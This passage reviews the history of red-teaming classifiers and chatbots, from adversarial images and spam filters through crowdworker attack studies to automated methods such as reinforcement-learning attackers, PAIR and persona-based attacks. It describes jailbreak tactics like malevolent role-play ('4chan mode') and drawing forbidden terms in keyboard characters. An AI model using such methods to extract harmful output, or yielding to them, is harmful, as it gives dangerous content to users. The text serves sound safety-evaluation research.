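This resembles hack and patch, but security engineers in the 1970s could at least aim for a core small enough to prove correct. No comparable general proof exists for the widely used machine-learning methods, though some defences offer narrower guarantees. In randomised smoothing, for example, the developer adds random noise to many copies of an input and takes the classifier's most common answer. For some inputs, this guarantees that no change below a certain size will alter the result, but it usually makes the classifier less accurate. Adversarial training has also held up fairly well, although it is slow and tends to make a classifier worse on ordinary pictures.

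Biggio and Roli also thought that researchers were measuring the wrong thing. Finding the smallest change that causes an error shows how sensitive a classifier is, but they argued that a real attacker would make as large a change as the situation allowed to get a confident mistake. They recommended plotting accuracy against the strength of the attack. In one of their tests, a robot's vision system mistook a bottle of laundry detergent for a cup. A defence that rejected unfamiliar inputs helped against small changes but not larger ones, and it caused some extra errors when there was no attack. Reporting accuracy only for small changes would have made the defence look much better than it was.

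### Attackers without a motive

By 2018, many papers had studied attackers who had to start from a given photograph and could alter each pixel only slightly. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), Justin Gilmer and colleagues argued that anyone who studies a set of rules for attackers as a security problem should provide at least one convincing example of a situation in which those rules apply. They would accept an honest attempt, even a rough outline, made without complete knowledge of the system.

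Spam passes this test easily. Real spammers want to get past filters and have to keep most of the message intact, or it won't sell anything. It is harder to think of a criminal who must leave a photograph looking untouched, because somebody who wants to get a forbidden picture past a filter can crop it, draw on it or choose another picture.

Evidence from real attacks mostly supports Gilmer. The attackers in the following cases used methods that don't require calculating gradients. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial detector of phishing pages, which imitate genuine websites to steal passwords. Among 4,600 images that the detector had marked as uncertain, the researchers found 100 adversarial examples, which attackers had made by simple methods such as cropping, masking and blurring. In the second half of 2020, the identity-checking service ID.me found more than 80,000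 attempts to get past its face checks, some by people wearing masks or holding up pictures of someone else. A man in New Jersey later used wigs.

Some researchers did meet Gilmer's standard. One group printed spectacle frames that made a face-recognition system mistake the wearer for someone else, and another put stickers on road signs. White-box tests assume the most knowledgeable attacker possible, but a limit of 0.01 per pixel excludes larger changes that anyone could make with simple tools, so the tests do not show the worst case, as their defenders usually claim. A guarantee against such tiny changes is useful for studying how networks work, but it does not make a system secure.

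### What chatbot testers took over

People who test chatbots inherited the practice of describing an attacker by goals, knowledge and abilities, and of distinguishing levels of access. A developer's own testers may be able to compute gradients through the language model, while most outsiders can only type messages and read the replies, much as Lowd and Meek's spammer could only see which messages arrived. The attack success rate corresponds to the share of spam that gets past a filter. Biggio and Roli's complaint also applies to this rate, which means little unless the tester states how strong the attack was, including the number of attempts and the length of the conversation.

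The gradient-sign method did not carry over directly to text. A tester can make a pixel 1% brighter but cannot change "doctor" by 1%, and replacing the word may change the meaning of the whole message. Researchers had to find other ways to search for attacks, and later automated much of the work with language models. The distance between two inputs also stopped being a good guide to whether they mean the same thing. Vassilev and colleagues mention an attack in which the user draws a forbidden term with keyboard characters. The chatbot then gives harmful information it would have refused to give if the user had typed the word normally, although the two requests mean the same thing to a human reader.

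Scoring was a bigger difficulty. An altered picture of a detergent bottle still shows a detergent bottle, so the label "cup" is clearly wrong. Because people had already marked 481 messages as spam, Dalvi and colleagues could count exactly how many got through. A chatbot's reply to a lonely or frightened person has no such label, and a judge may have to read the whole conversation to assess one sentence in it.

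For chatbots and similar systems, Vassilev and colleagues add a category for misuse, in which someone tries to get round the developer's restrictions. They leave out failures that arise without an adversary. The tester who posed as a patient in the medicine example fits their scheme because the tester was deliberately trying to make the chatbot fail. A real patient who threw away her pills and wanted reassurance would fall outside it, even if she typed the same messages and got the same reply.

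## Paying people to make chatbots misbehave

The research on filters mostly used simulated spammers. In *Beat the Machine* (2011), Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost instead paid members of the public to find web pages that a classifier got wrong.

The classifier flagged hate speech so that advertisers could keep their ads away from it. Fewer than one web page in 1,000 contained any. Suppose the classifier is right about 95% of pages with hate speech and 95% of pages without it, and someone checks 20,000 pages at random. About 20 of them contain hate speech, and the classifier misses one of those. The checker has to read all 20,000 pages to find it, including about 1,000 harmless ones that the classifier wrongly flagged.

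Companies usually had people check the pages the classifier was least certain about. This finds more mistakes, but mostly ones the owner could have expected. Attenberg and colleagues wanted to find the "unknown unknowns", where the classifier was confident but wrong.

The researchers recruited workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for small payments. A worker earned 1 cent for every five pages submitted, and up to 50 cents for a page that fooled the classifier. In the first version, workers could wait hours to hear whether they had succeeded, so the researchers began showing them the classifier's result immediately. Workers found it much easier to submit harmless pages that the classifier flagged than hate speech that it missed. Some submitted random pages and insisted that the classifier was wrong. The researchers then set a separate task for each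 kind of mistake, and made the bonus proportional to the classifier's confidence in its wrong answer.

In the hate-speech task, the classifier had misjudged 27% of the pages that workers submitted, compared with 9% of the pages in an ordinary check. For a second classifier, which looked for adult content, the figures were 25% and 16%. In a quarter of the mistakes that workers found, the classifier had been completely confident. Workers chose what to submit after seeing the classifier's verdict, so the 27% is not an estimate of how often it went wrong on the web. But the mistakes had enough in common for a new classifier to learn to sort them.

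Later researchers kept the instant feedback and the separate judges. *Adversarial Test Set for Image Classification* describes a 2020 public contest that rewarded people for finding photographs that classifiers mislabelled. The bonus for confident mistakes was not widely adopted in the chatbot studies below.

### Builders and breakers

Ettinger, Rao and colleagues organised Build It Break It, a contest for language software, and describe it in *Towards Linguistically Generalizable NLP Systems* (2017). They took the idea from a contest in writing secure programs. Builder teams wrote programs to decide whether a sentence from a film review was favourable. Breaker teams attacked these programs with pairs of sentences, each made up of a real sentence and a slightly altered version. In one example, "I love this movie!" becomes "I'm mad for this movie!", which a crude program might mark as unfavourable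 because of the word "mad".

A pair broke a program if the program got one sentence right and the other wrong. If the two sentences differed in only one respect, the organisers could tell what had caused the failure. They scored each breaker team as

score = (1/N) Σ (accuracy of program i × share of the team's pairs that broke program i)

where N is the number of programs and the accuracy comes from ordinary sentences. Breaking a good program therefore earned more than breaking a poor one.

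Each of the six programs broke on between 24% and 29% of the pairs. Teams from Utrecht and Ohio State, which used their knowledge of grammar, sarcasm and the world, scored 31 and 29. A Melbourne team that generated its pairs automatically, with some human checking, scored 19. The Ohio State team turned one sentence from blame to praise by changing "a little too willing" to "just willing enough", and all six programs missed the change.

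Few people took part. A second task, answering questions about a sentence, attracted no outside builders and only one team of breakers. The organisers thought researchers might be reluctant to let others break their work. They also found some of the breakers' labels questionable, which is a serious problem because the label determines whether an attack succeeded.

Nobody had to repair the programs. Later researchers still alternated between building and breaking, but they added a repair stage and replaced the academic teams with paid workers. They also dropped the matched pairs, which let workers attack more freely but made it harder to tell what caused each failure.

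### Tay

Ettinger and colleagues expected users to attack any released language program for fun. This had already happened to Tay, a Microsoft chatbot released in March 2016 that posted on Twitter and learned from the people who wrote to it. Some of them wrote abuse or told it to repeat abuse, and Tay was soon posting racist and sexist messages. Microsoft withdrew it in less than a day.

These users had changed a chatbot's behaviour without breaking into anything. In Barreno and colleagues' terms, teaching Tay abuse was a causative attack because it altered what the chatbot learned, while making it repeat a slogan was an exploratory attack.

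In *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2020) agree with other researchers that the lesson of Tay is to expect attacks, and plan for them, when releasing a chatbot that learns from its users. They also cite evidence that people treat chatbots worse than they treat each other. In one study, people used almost 30 times as much profanity with the chatbot Cleverbot as with a human partner.

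Xu and colleagues argue that a chatbot trained only on polite conversation would not have learned how to answer a hostile message. Their own models often copied what the user had just said, and chatbots of the time tended to agree with people. Developers have since largely stopped letting chatbots learn directly from strangers in public. This deals with Tay's particular weakness, but a user can still lead a chatbot into a bad reply within a single conversation.

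### Build it, break it, fix it, repeat

Researchers at Facebook decided to collect attacks on purpose. Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019), in *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, wanted a classifier that would recognise offensive messages even from people who were trying to get past it. They worked in four steps:

1. Build: train a classifier on comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages that people have marked as offensive or safe.
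2. Break: pay crowdworkers, people who do small tasks online, to write offensive messages that the classifier passes as safe.
3. Fix: retrain the classifier on the messages that fooled it, together with the Wikipedia comments.
4. Repeat: give the workers the new classifier to attack.

Dinan and colleagues counted a message as offensive if it would be out of place in a friendly chat with a new online acquaintance. Like Weissman's security policy, this definition determined what counted as success, but each worker had to interpret it.

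Workers could earn up to five points in a session, with two tries at each point. The points did not affect their pay. From the second round, a message earned a point only if it got past both the original classifier and the latest one. Workers averaged 4.56 points in the first round, 2.56 in the second and 1.6 in the third.

Workers also swore less when they had to fool a classifier. Dinan and colleagues had workers write 3,000 offensive messages without that task, and 18% contained profanity, compared with 2.6% of the attacks in the first round and 1.2% in the third. In the attacks, workers turned to negation, figures of speech such as "snakes hiding in the grass", and remarks that offend only readers who know, for example, that many cultures object to eating cats.

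Dinan and colleagues measured each classifier by its F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged messages that really are offensive) with recall (the share of offensive messages that it flags):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

One in ten messages in the tests on attacks was offensive. A classifier that flagged every message would have perfect recall but only 10% precision, giving it an F1 of 18%.

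| F1 (%) on | Original classifier | Retrained on 3,000 ordinary messages | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia comments | 83.3 | 82.1 | 81.3 | 78.9 | 78.0 |
| Round 1 attacks | 0 | 68.6 | 71.8 | 79.0 | 78.2 |
| Round 2 attacks | 0 | 31.8 | 0 | 64.4 | 62.1 |
| Round 3 attacks | 0 | 13.7 | 32.1 | 0 | 59.9 |

The zeros result from the study's design, because workers could submit only messages that those classifiers had passed as safe. The bottom row has the best evidence that attacks are a useful way to collect training data. Retraining on 3,000 ordinary offensive messages gave an F1 of 13.7% against the third round's attacks, while retraining on the same number of attacks gave 59.9%. The comparison somewhat favours the attack data, because its training and test messages came from the same rounds. Workers also didn't attack the final classifier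 with single messages, so its resistance to new attacks of that kind is unknown.

Retraining also reduced precision on the Wikipedia comments from 85% to 71%, so more than a quarter of the comments the final classifier flagged were harmless.

Dinan and colleagues then gave workers the beginning of a conversation between two people and asked them to continue it offensively. A reply such as "Yes, you should definitely do it!" is harmless by itself, but not as an answer to "Should I hurt myself?" Workers found the final classifier easier to fool this way, and their average score rose to 2.89 points, since they no longer had to put the offence into words themselves. For example, when one speaker in a sample conversation said that she loved to read, a worker replied that reading the menu didn't count.

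The researchers retrained the classifier on these replies, with and without the preceding conversation. Including the conversation, with the last message marked off from the rest, raised F1 from 59.0% to 66.4%. For a much simpler classifier, which averaged the words together, including the conversation lowered F1 from 37.1% to 23.6%.

Later testers kept the rounds of attack and repair and increasingly judged each message by what came before it, but they targeted what the chatbot itself said. In this study, people wrote all the offensive messages, and the classifier could have been used just as well to moderate a forum.

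### Provoking the chatbot itself

*Bot-Adversarial Dialogue for Safe Conversational Agents* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2021) describes how Facebook researchers had workers try to provoke chatbots into unsafe replies. Each worker talked to a chatbot for 14 turns and marked each of its replies as safe or unsafe. For an unsafe reply, the worker also guessed what share of the population would object to it. Three other people then checked the labels.

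This produced 5,784 conversations containing 78,874 messages. About 40% of the messages were offensive, and a third of those came from the chatbots. Workers improved with practice, both from one task to the next and within a conversation, which suggests they were learning each chatbot's weaknesses. The wording of their instructions also made a measurable difference.

Xu and colleagues used the conversations to train a new classifier and placed it between the chatbot and the user. If it flagged a message from either of them, the program changed the subject to one of 1,087 safe topics, such as paddleboarding. They tested the chatbot with and without the classifier by having it write the next reply in 180 conversations that workers had already had with various chatbots. People judged 55% of the replies safe without the classifier and 94.4% with it. When asked which version they would prefer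 for a long conversation, people showed no significant preference.

A result of 94.4% means 10 unsafe replies in 180. It probably overstates the protection, because the workers had written their attacks for other chatbots and could not adapt them to this one. The test therefore does not meet Tramèr and colleagues' demand for adaptive attacks. Xu and colleagues chose a fixed set to make comparisons fairer, since every chatbot faces the same 180 attacks from equally skilled workers.

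The bigger weakness is how safety was defined. If the woman in the medicine example had told this chatbot that she had thrown away her pills, and the classifier had flagged her message, the chatbot would have suggested a chat about paddleboarding. A judge looking for offensive language would have passed that reply. In their longer 2020 paper, Xu and colleagues treated medical advice and relationships as topics for a chatbot to avoid, and did not study how it should respond to someone who talks about self-harm. That limit was reasonable for a chatbot that could not give sound advice, but it is of no use for one that people consult about their health or their marriage.

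Later developers kept the multi-turn attacks, and many still put a classifier between the model and the user. They replaced the random change of subject with trained refusals and, eventually, attempts to answer helpfully.

### Anthropic's 38,961 attacks

The AI company Anthropic repeated the exercise on a larger scale and with stronger models. For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) recruited 324 workers in the United States, 307 through Mechanical Turk and 17 through Upwork, a website for freelancers. Mechanical Turk workers earned $7.50 to $9.50 for each set of five conversations, and Upwork workers earned $20 an hour.

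Anthropic told the workers to "make the AI behave badly" by getting it to say obnoxious, offensive or harmful things. They saw a short list of possible topics but could choose their own. Anthropic also asked them to be creative, avoid obvious profanity and stick to one topic per conversation. Before starting, each worker wrote a sentence or two about the planned attack.

At every turn, the worker saw two replies and picked the more harmful one. This gave each message two chances of producing a bad reply. Anthropic used the thousands of resulting comparisons to train a second model, called a preference model, to score replies for harmlessness. At the end of the conversation, the worker rated the attack from 0 (not successful) to 4 (very successful). Ganguli and colleagues chose not to define "harmful" and relied on the workers' judgement.

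They compared four types of model. The plain model was given one sample conversation to show the format. The prompted model was given 14, in which an assistant was helpful, honest and harmless. In the third type, called rejection sampling, the prompted model wrote 16 replies and the preference model chose the two least harmful. The fourth was trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback, with the preference model's scores as the reward. Each type came in three sizes, measured in parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. The table gives the number of attacks on each.

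| Parameters | Plain | Prompted | Rejection sampling | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7 billion | 1,151 | 2,044 | 1,445 | 2,498 |
| 13 billion | 2,587 | 2,174 | 1,263 | 2,292 |
| 52 billion | 1,414 | 17,739 | 1,273 | 3,081 |

Almost half of the attacks were on the largest prompted model, because Anthropic used those conversations to train the preference model. Workers did not know which model they were attacking.

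Workers rated about 35% of all attacks as successful. They found the prompted model no harder to attack than the plain one. This surprised Ganguli and colleagues, whose earlier tests with a fixed set of questions had suggested that the 14 sample conversations made a model much less toxic. They suspected that the fixed questions had been less adversarial than the live attacks. The model with rejection sampling was the hardest to attack, but largely because its replies were evasive.

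The paper's best-known finding is that models trained by reinforcement learning became harder to attack as they grew, but the evidence for this is weaker than it looks. The trend appears in the preference model's scores, and Anthropic had trained these models to do well on those same scores. The workers' ratings showed no clear trend with size.

Those ratings had problems too. Ganguli and colleagues took 500 attacks on the largest prompted model and 500 on the largest reinforcement-learning model, and had three other people rate each one. They measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa:

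κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. On the five-point scale, the attacker and the three reviewers had a kappa of 0.32. Reducing the scale to success or failure raised it to 0.49, and leaving out the attacker raised it to 0.55. If two raters would agree half the time by chance, a kappa of 0.55 means that they agree on about 78% of conversations. That may be enough to compare averages over thousands of attacks, but it is too little to judge reliably whether a particular reply was harmful.

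The reviewers also labelled the aim of each attack with up to two of 20 tags. The five most common were discrimination and injustice, hate speech and offensive language, violence and incitement, non-violent unethical behaviour such as lying or cheating, and bullying and harassment. Among these, attempts to elicit unethical behaviour succeeded relatively often, perhaps because they were subtler. Self-harm, child abuse and terrorism were among the less common tags. Many attacks were tagged "other", so the list had substantial gaps.

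Anthropic published the attacks. It estimated that the workers alone cost at least $60,000, or about $1.50 per attack. It argued that the data would help people who could not afford to collect their own, but acknowledged that someone could also use it to train a harmful model.

Developers kept much of this design, including open-ended attacks and the use of results in training. Models now do much of the work of producing attacks in bulk, and companies turned to specialists for subjects that ordinary workers cannot judge.

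### Why crowds return to easy harms

Some workers saved time with a template, asking for an insulting term that began with a particular letter and targeted a particular group, then changing the letter or the group and asking again. Ganguli and colleagues considered these attacks low quality and attributed them to the incentives on Mechanical Turk, where people earn more by finishing more tasks. At $7.50 for five conversations, a worker who finishes a set in ten minutes instead of thirty earns $45 an hour instead of $15.

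Playing the tired patient in the medicine example takes ten or more messages, but under this scheme it paid no more than asking for a single insult. The tester playing the patient also needs to know enough about antidepressants to recognise a dangerous reply, whereas anyone can recognise an insult. Ganguli and colleagues had this problem with requests for bomb-making instructions, because they could not tell whether the workers knew enough chemistry to judge whether the answers would work.

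About 50 workers made roughly 80% of the attacks, so a few people's habits could shape the whole collection. The instructions probably mattered too, since workers told to make a chatbot say obnoxious and offensive things will naturally start with insults.

The earlier studies suggest that good design can reduce this problem. In the study by Attenberg and colleagues, workers looked for the easy kind of mistake until the researchers made finding the harder kind a separate task. In the study by Dinan and colleagues, workers nearly stopped swearing once a classifier caught it. But in both cases the researchers already knew which easy approach to discourage. A developer looking for harms nobody has thought of can't know this in advance.

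Crowdworkers also missed attacks that Anthropic's staff found. The staff could get the reinforcement-learning model to produce offensive text by asking it to play a malevolent character, for example to enter "4chan mode", named after a web forum notorious for abuse. The published data contained no attacks of this kind and no requests for harmful computer code, although the models could write code. Ganguli and colleagues suggested bringing in outside specialists and letting workers mark attacks that needed expert judgement.

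Neither change would have addressed how short the conversations were. Most lasted between one and four turns, and workers usually then moved on to a new topic. A chatbot that gave sound advice on the first evening would have passed, even if it encouraged a lonely user to drop her friends after a month.

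## Language models that attack language models

Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) produced half a million test questions for *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* without paying anyone to write them. Ganguli and colleagues paid about $1.50 per attack, so half a million attacks would have cost them about $750,000. Most of Perez and Huang's team worked at the AI company DeepMind, and they published six months before Anthropic released its crowdworkers' attacks.

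In their method, one language model, the attacker, writes a question, and the chatbot under test replies. A classifier then reads both and estimates the probability that the reply is offensive. The researchers counted a reply as a failure if this probability was at least 50%.

The chatbot and the attacker were both Gopher, DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter model, and the chatbot was given a hand-written introduction that set up the conversation. Perez and colleagues saw using the same model as an advantage, because an attacker that has learned from the same text as its target should tend to raise the subjects on which the target goes wrong. The classifier was a smaller version of Gopher, trained on the conversations in which Xu and colleagues' workers provoked Facebook's chatbots, so people's labels still determined what counted as offensive.

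### Success against variety

In the simplest version, called zero-shot generation, the researchers gave the attacking model the words "List of questions to ask someone:" followed by the number 1, and it continued the list. Most of its questions were ordinary ones about work, family and hobbies. The classifier labelled 18,444 of the replies, or 3.7%, as offensive.

The researchers then used these results to find harder questions. In few-shot generation, a program adds five of the earlier questions to the list before the attacker continues it. The program picks each question with a probability proportional to exp(r/T), where r is the classifier's score for the reply and T is 0.1, so it is about 3,000 times as likely to pick a question that scored 0.9 as one that scored 0.1. In supervised learning, the researchers train the attacker on the questions that worked, so that it writes similar ones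 more often.

Reinforcement learning goes further. The attacker earns a reward of −ln(1 − r) for each question, which is 0.7 when the classifier gives the reply a 50% chance of being offensive and 4.6 at 99%. An attacker trained only on this reward could end up repeating its single best question. To prevent that, the researchers added a penalty for moving away from the model's original probabilities:

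loss = α × (distance from the original model) + (1 − α) × (loss from the reward)

A smaller α gives the attacker more freedom to pursue the reward. The table compares the methods with the opening questions that Xu and colleagues' crowdworkers wrote. Overlap measures how much wording each question shares with the question most similar to it, so lower overlap means more variety.

| Source of questions | Offensive replies (%) | Overlap between questions | Offensive questions (%) |
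|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 3.7 | 42.3 | 2.3 |
| Few-shot | 7.7 | 44.3 | 7.1 |
| Supervised learning | 8.7 | 49.8 | 9.0 |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.4 | 13.9 | 51.8 | 13.5 |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.35 | 27.7 | 79.3 | 19.5 |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.3 | 42.3 | 84.4 | 18.9 |
| Crowdworkers | 11.7 | 48.5 | 35.6 |

At α = 0.3 the attacker succeeded more than ten times as often as the zero-shot version, but 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible". Asking the chatbot what it would do if it were invisible tended to work, so the attacker kept doing it. A developer who received a thousand failures like this would learn about only one weakness. At α = 0.4 the attacker did about as well as the crowdworkers on both success and variety.

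An attacker can succeed more often without losing variety. With few-shot generation and a much lower T, an attacker with only 7 billion parameters reached a 13.4% success rate with an overlap of 33.7, better than the crowdworkers on both measures. But 36% of its questions were offensive. A developer worried about how a chatbot treats polite users would learn more from the zero-shot questions, which show the chatbot insulting people without provocation.

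The automated attacks also found phrases that people had missed. Of the 100 most likely to make a reply offensive, 37 never appeared in Xu and colleagues' conversations. Perez and colleagues also traced a joke the chatbot told about dyslexic people to 546 copies in its training data. A developer could delete those copies before training the next version.

The researchers also had the attacker and the chatbot talk for up to 16 messages. When the attacker was trying to provoke the chatbot, offensive replies tended to become more common as the conversation went on, and one offensive reply made the next more likely. Later testers used a similar set-up with simulated users who were not attackers.

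### Counting rare failures

The percentages of offensive replies in the table are attack success rates. The same chatbot scored anywhere from 3.7% to 42.3%, depending on who or what wrote the questions. An attack success rate therefore describes a particular combination of attack, target and judge. It does not measure how often ordinary users will encounter the failure, which may be much rarer for them.

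Suppose the chatbot in the medicine example congratulates a patient on throwing away her pills in one out of every 10,000 such conversations. If a million patients have that conversation, it does so about 100 times. A tester who simulates 1,000 of these conversations has this chance of seeing the failure at least once:

1 − (1 − 0.0001)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%

More than nine in ten testers would find nothing. A tester needs about 30,000 conversations for a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour. Most groups of people can't hold that many, but a program easily can.

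The same arithmetic shows what a clean result is worth. If a tester runs 300 tests and sees no failure, the highest failure rate p that is still plausible at 95% confidence satisfies

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05

which gives p ≈ 1%. For any large number of clean tests n, the limit is roughly 3/n. A limit of 1% still allows 10,000 failures in a million conversations. After 500,000 clean tests it would be six in a million.

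This puts a number on Anderson's complaint that the owner learns nothing from a failed break-in, but the number holds only if the judge catches every failure. If the judge misses half of them, 300 clean tests are compatible with a failure rate of 2%. The tests must also be independent of each other and resemble what users will type. Thousands of questions about being invisible amount to little more than one test. Perez and colleagues therefore say that a clean result is evidence of low risk only for the kind of questions tested.

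### Later methods

Researchers have since tried to get high success rates without the repetition. *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (2024) keeps the reinforcement learning but adds techniques that push the attacker to explore, so it doesn't settle on one successful pattern.

Other methods improve one message at a time without further training the attacker. In Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement (PAIR), the attacker writes a message and sends it to the target. A judge scores the reply from 1 to 10. The attacker reads its own message, the reply and the score, and writes a new version. It stops when it succeeds or after 20 attempts. This process resembles what a patient human tester does, and it works on a chatbot whose internals are secret.

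Rainbow Teaming is a method designed to produce varied attacks. The researchers draw up a grid with kinds of harm along one side and styles of attack along the other. A language model rewrites existing test messages to fit each combination, and the program keeps the most effective ones for each square, so a very effective attack in one square can't displace those in other squares. However, the program searches only the combinations the researchers chose.

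An outsider can use any of these methods against a commercial chatbot. Perez and colleagues thought developers still had some advantages, because they can test a model before release and without the message limits that companies place on customers.

### What the instructions change

Every automated attack starts from something a person wrote, even if it is only "List of questions to ask someone". In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) investigated how much that wording matters. Psychologists call it a framing effect when the way a problem is presented changes how people respond to it.

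The researchers first reviewed 228 earlier exercises and methods, 38 of them manual and 190 automated, and identified 13 ways in which the instructions to testers varied. Four concern the text itself: how narrowly it names the subject, how long it is, whether it gives examples and whether it defines harm. The other nine are the testers' expertise, the system under attack, the rules of conduct, the division of roles, the method for judging results, the format for reporting them, the limits on time or attempts, whether testers work at the same time, and what they get for taking part. Instructions for people often list forbidden actions, while instructions for models commonly say that no ethical limits apply, perhaps because the models would otherwise refuse.

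For the experiment, Feffer and colleagues took the instructions from five exercises with human testers. One set came from Ganguli and colleagues and one from Xu and colleagues, who had given them to their workers. The others came from the Korean university KAIST, the security company Gray Swan and the UK's AI Security Institute. A language model rewrote each set for three kinds of harm (to autonomy, to the body and to psychological health) at three levels of specificity, producing 45 instruction sets. For psychological harm, the broadest version named only that category, the next named self-harm, and the narrowest added an example of a request for a method of self-injury.

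The attacker, a small model named GLM-4.7-Flash, wrote 100 attacks for each set and refined them with PAIR. It used them on five models with publicly available weights, for a total of 22,500 attacks, of which 20,812 produced usable results. Another model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored each reply from 1 to 10, and a score of 6 or more counted as a success. The table gives the attack success rates in per cent.

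| Instructions | Autonomy | Physical | Psychological | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | 19.2 | 14.6 | 20.7 | 18.3 |
| Narrower | 18.9 | 13.1 | 16.0 | 16.1 |
| Narrowest | 15.3 | 12.5 | 22.7 | 17.3 |
| Short | 16.9 | 10.9 | 24.3 | 18.0 |
| Medium length | 15.9 | 13.3 | 15.1 | 14.9 |
| Long | 19.9 | 15.7 | 23.2 | 19.2 |
| With examples | 25.3 | 18.4 | 20.7 | 21.7 |
| Without examples | 12.9 | 10.4 | 19.1 | 14.4 |
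| With definitions of harm | 15.8 | 13.8 | 15.5 | 15.1 |
| Without definitions | 19.2 | 13.3 | 22.6 | 18.7 |

Overall, instructions of medium specificity or length were the least successful. Including examples was associated with more successes, while including definitions was associated with fewer. From reading some of the attacks, Feffer and colleagues guess that short instructions leave the attacking model free to use its existing knowledge and long ones give it material for a pretext, while medium ones restrict it without helping.

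Psychological harm was the only one of the three for which the narrowest instructions did best on average, but results varied widely between targets. With those instructions, the attacker succeeded 33% of the time against the oldest target and 12% against GLM-5.2, the largest, where the broad instructions did slightly better. Attacks aimed at a named poison succeeded against GLM-5.2 only 5% of the time. This may mean its developers had prepared it better for questions about poisons than about self-harm.

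Examples made little difference to the rate of psychological harm, but definitions were associated with a fall of almost a third, from 22.6% to 15.5%. Two teams could therefore test the same chatbots for psychological harm and report quite different rates because only one had defined it. A definition is still worth including, because without one a team can't say what it has counted. The experiment also covered only a small part of psychological harm. Two of its three levels were about self-harm, and none of the attacks tested what months of conversation might do to a lonely user.

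These results are less solid than 20,812 attacks might suggest. Feffer and colleagues deliberately varied only the harm and its specificity, and a narrower instruction sometimes changed the subject, as when the one under "autonomy" was about copyright. They looked at length, examples and definitions only afterwards. Only two of the five original texts had examples and only two had definitions, so the study is in effect a very precise comparison of five texts.

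The researchers repeated the experiment with a stronger, unnamed commercial model as the attacker. Specificity and length still mattered, but examples and definitions now had a statistically significant effect only when the researchers did not control for other differences between the five texts. Length had no significant effect when the commercial model was the only target, so specificity was the most consistent finding.

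Feffer and colleagues also claim that the choice of harm matters nearly as much as the choice of target, but this is true only when the targets are about equally easy to attack, as the first five were. For those five, their statistical model found that a typical change of harm multiplied the odds of success by 1.24, and a typical change of target by 1.31. These would raise a success rate of 17% to about 20% and 21%. When the researchers added the commercial model, which was much more resistant, the figure for targets rose to about 5.7, enough to raise 17% to 54%. Their practical advice, which does not depend on the claim, is that testers should publish their instructions with their success rates, or at least describe the instructions along the 13 dimensions.

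The experiment simulated testers, and real ones would probably react differently. Workers hired by Ganguli and colleagues turned to quick, easy attacks because they earned more that way, whereas GLM-4.7-Flash had no such incentive. A human tester might also read "psychological harm" and think of something that happened to a friend. Feffer and colleagues say that simulations cannot replace research with people, and they hope their own will encourage such research.

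### Choosing the harm and trusting the judge

Perez's team redirected their search by changing one line of the attacker's prompt to request questions about a person's phone number. Of the chatbot's 100,000 replies, 3,206 contained a phone number. Some gave the number of a suicide hotline when nobody had asked for help, which could tie up the line for those who needed it. The team found the problem because they looked for it specifically. The offensiveness classifier would have passed most of these replies, because a phone number is not rude.

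A program could likewise play the patient in the medicine example thousands of times a night, but someone must first decide which replies to her count as failures. That decision depends on what the developer owes her, which more computing power won't settle.

The judge then has to apply the decision. A few lines of code that look for the right pattern of digits were enough to detect phone numbers, but offensiveness was harder to detect. Perez and colleagues found that their classifier flagged the attacker's questions 3.5 times as often as the chatbot's replies. In the training conversations, a worker trying to provoke the chatbot always spoke first, so the provocations were all in odd-numbered messages, and the classifier had learned to treat an odd position as a sign of offence. When the researchers put "Hello" in front of each question, which moved it to an even position, the share of flagged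 questions fell by a factor of 3.5.

When failures are rare, even a classifier with a low error rate can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose 1% of a chatbot's replies are offensive, and the classifier catches 85% of them but wrongly flags 3% of the harmless ones. It will flag 3.8% of all replies, and nearly four out of five of those will be harmless. These rates are invented, but the total is close to the 3.7% in the zero-shot test, so we can't tell from that figure alone how many of the 18,444 failures were real.

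Reinforcement learning makes this worse because the classifier determines the attacker's reward, so the attacker can learn to exploit the classifier's mistakes. The printable replies about invisibility were mild. In one, the chatbot says it could get away with all sorts of stuff. Part of the 42.3% success rate may come from an overcautious classifier.

Judging remains difficult when the judge is a large language model. Feffer and colleagues concede that a different judge could have given completely different success rates. Perez and colleagues recommend having people or other classifiers check what the classifier flags. They also suggest lowering the classifier's threshold to catch more failures, though this creates more false alarms.

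### Giving people control of the search

In *PersonaTeaming*, Deng, Jha and colleagues (2026) tried to combine a program's speed with a person's ideas about who might be talking. The researchers, at Apple and Carnegie Mellon University, added personas to RainbowPlus, a later version of Rainbow Teaming. A persona is a short description of an imagined person, with details such as age, work, background and habits. The language model GPT-4o rewrites each test message as that person might put it.

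One study added two kinds of persona, red-teaming experts and ordinary users, to the attack method RainbowPlus and tested it on six models from the GPT, Gemini and Qwen families. RainbowPlus alone succeeded 15.3% of the time. With a "historical revisionist" persona, which moved requests into the past, the rate rose to 25.7%. The stay-at-home mother and yoga instructor personas did slightly worse than no persona, at 14.3% and 13.3%.

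In another version, the program invents a new persona for each message. GPT-4o rates how well the new and current personas suit the message, and the program keeps the better one. With invented experts, the success rate was 22.3% and the messages were more varied than without personas. Invented ordinary users produced the most varied messages but succeeded only 16.0% of the time. Deng and colleagues infer that success depends on a persona's motives and variety on its background. They may be right, but the two kinds of persona differed in several ways at once. Giving an ordinary user, such as a yoga instructor, a strong motive would have been a better test.

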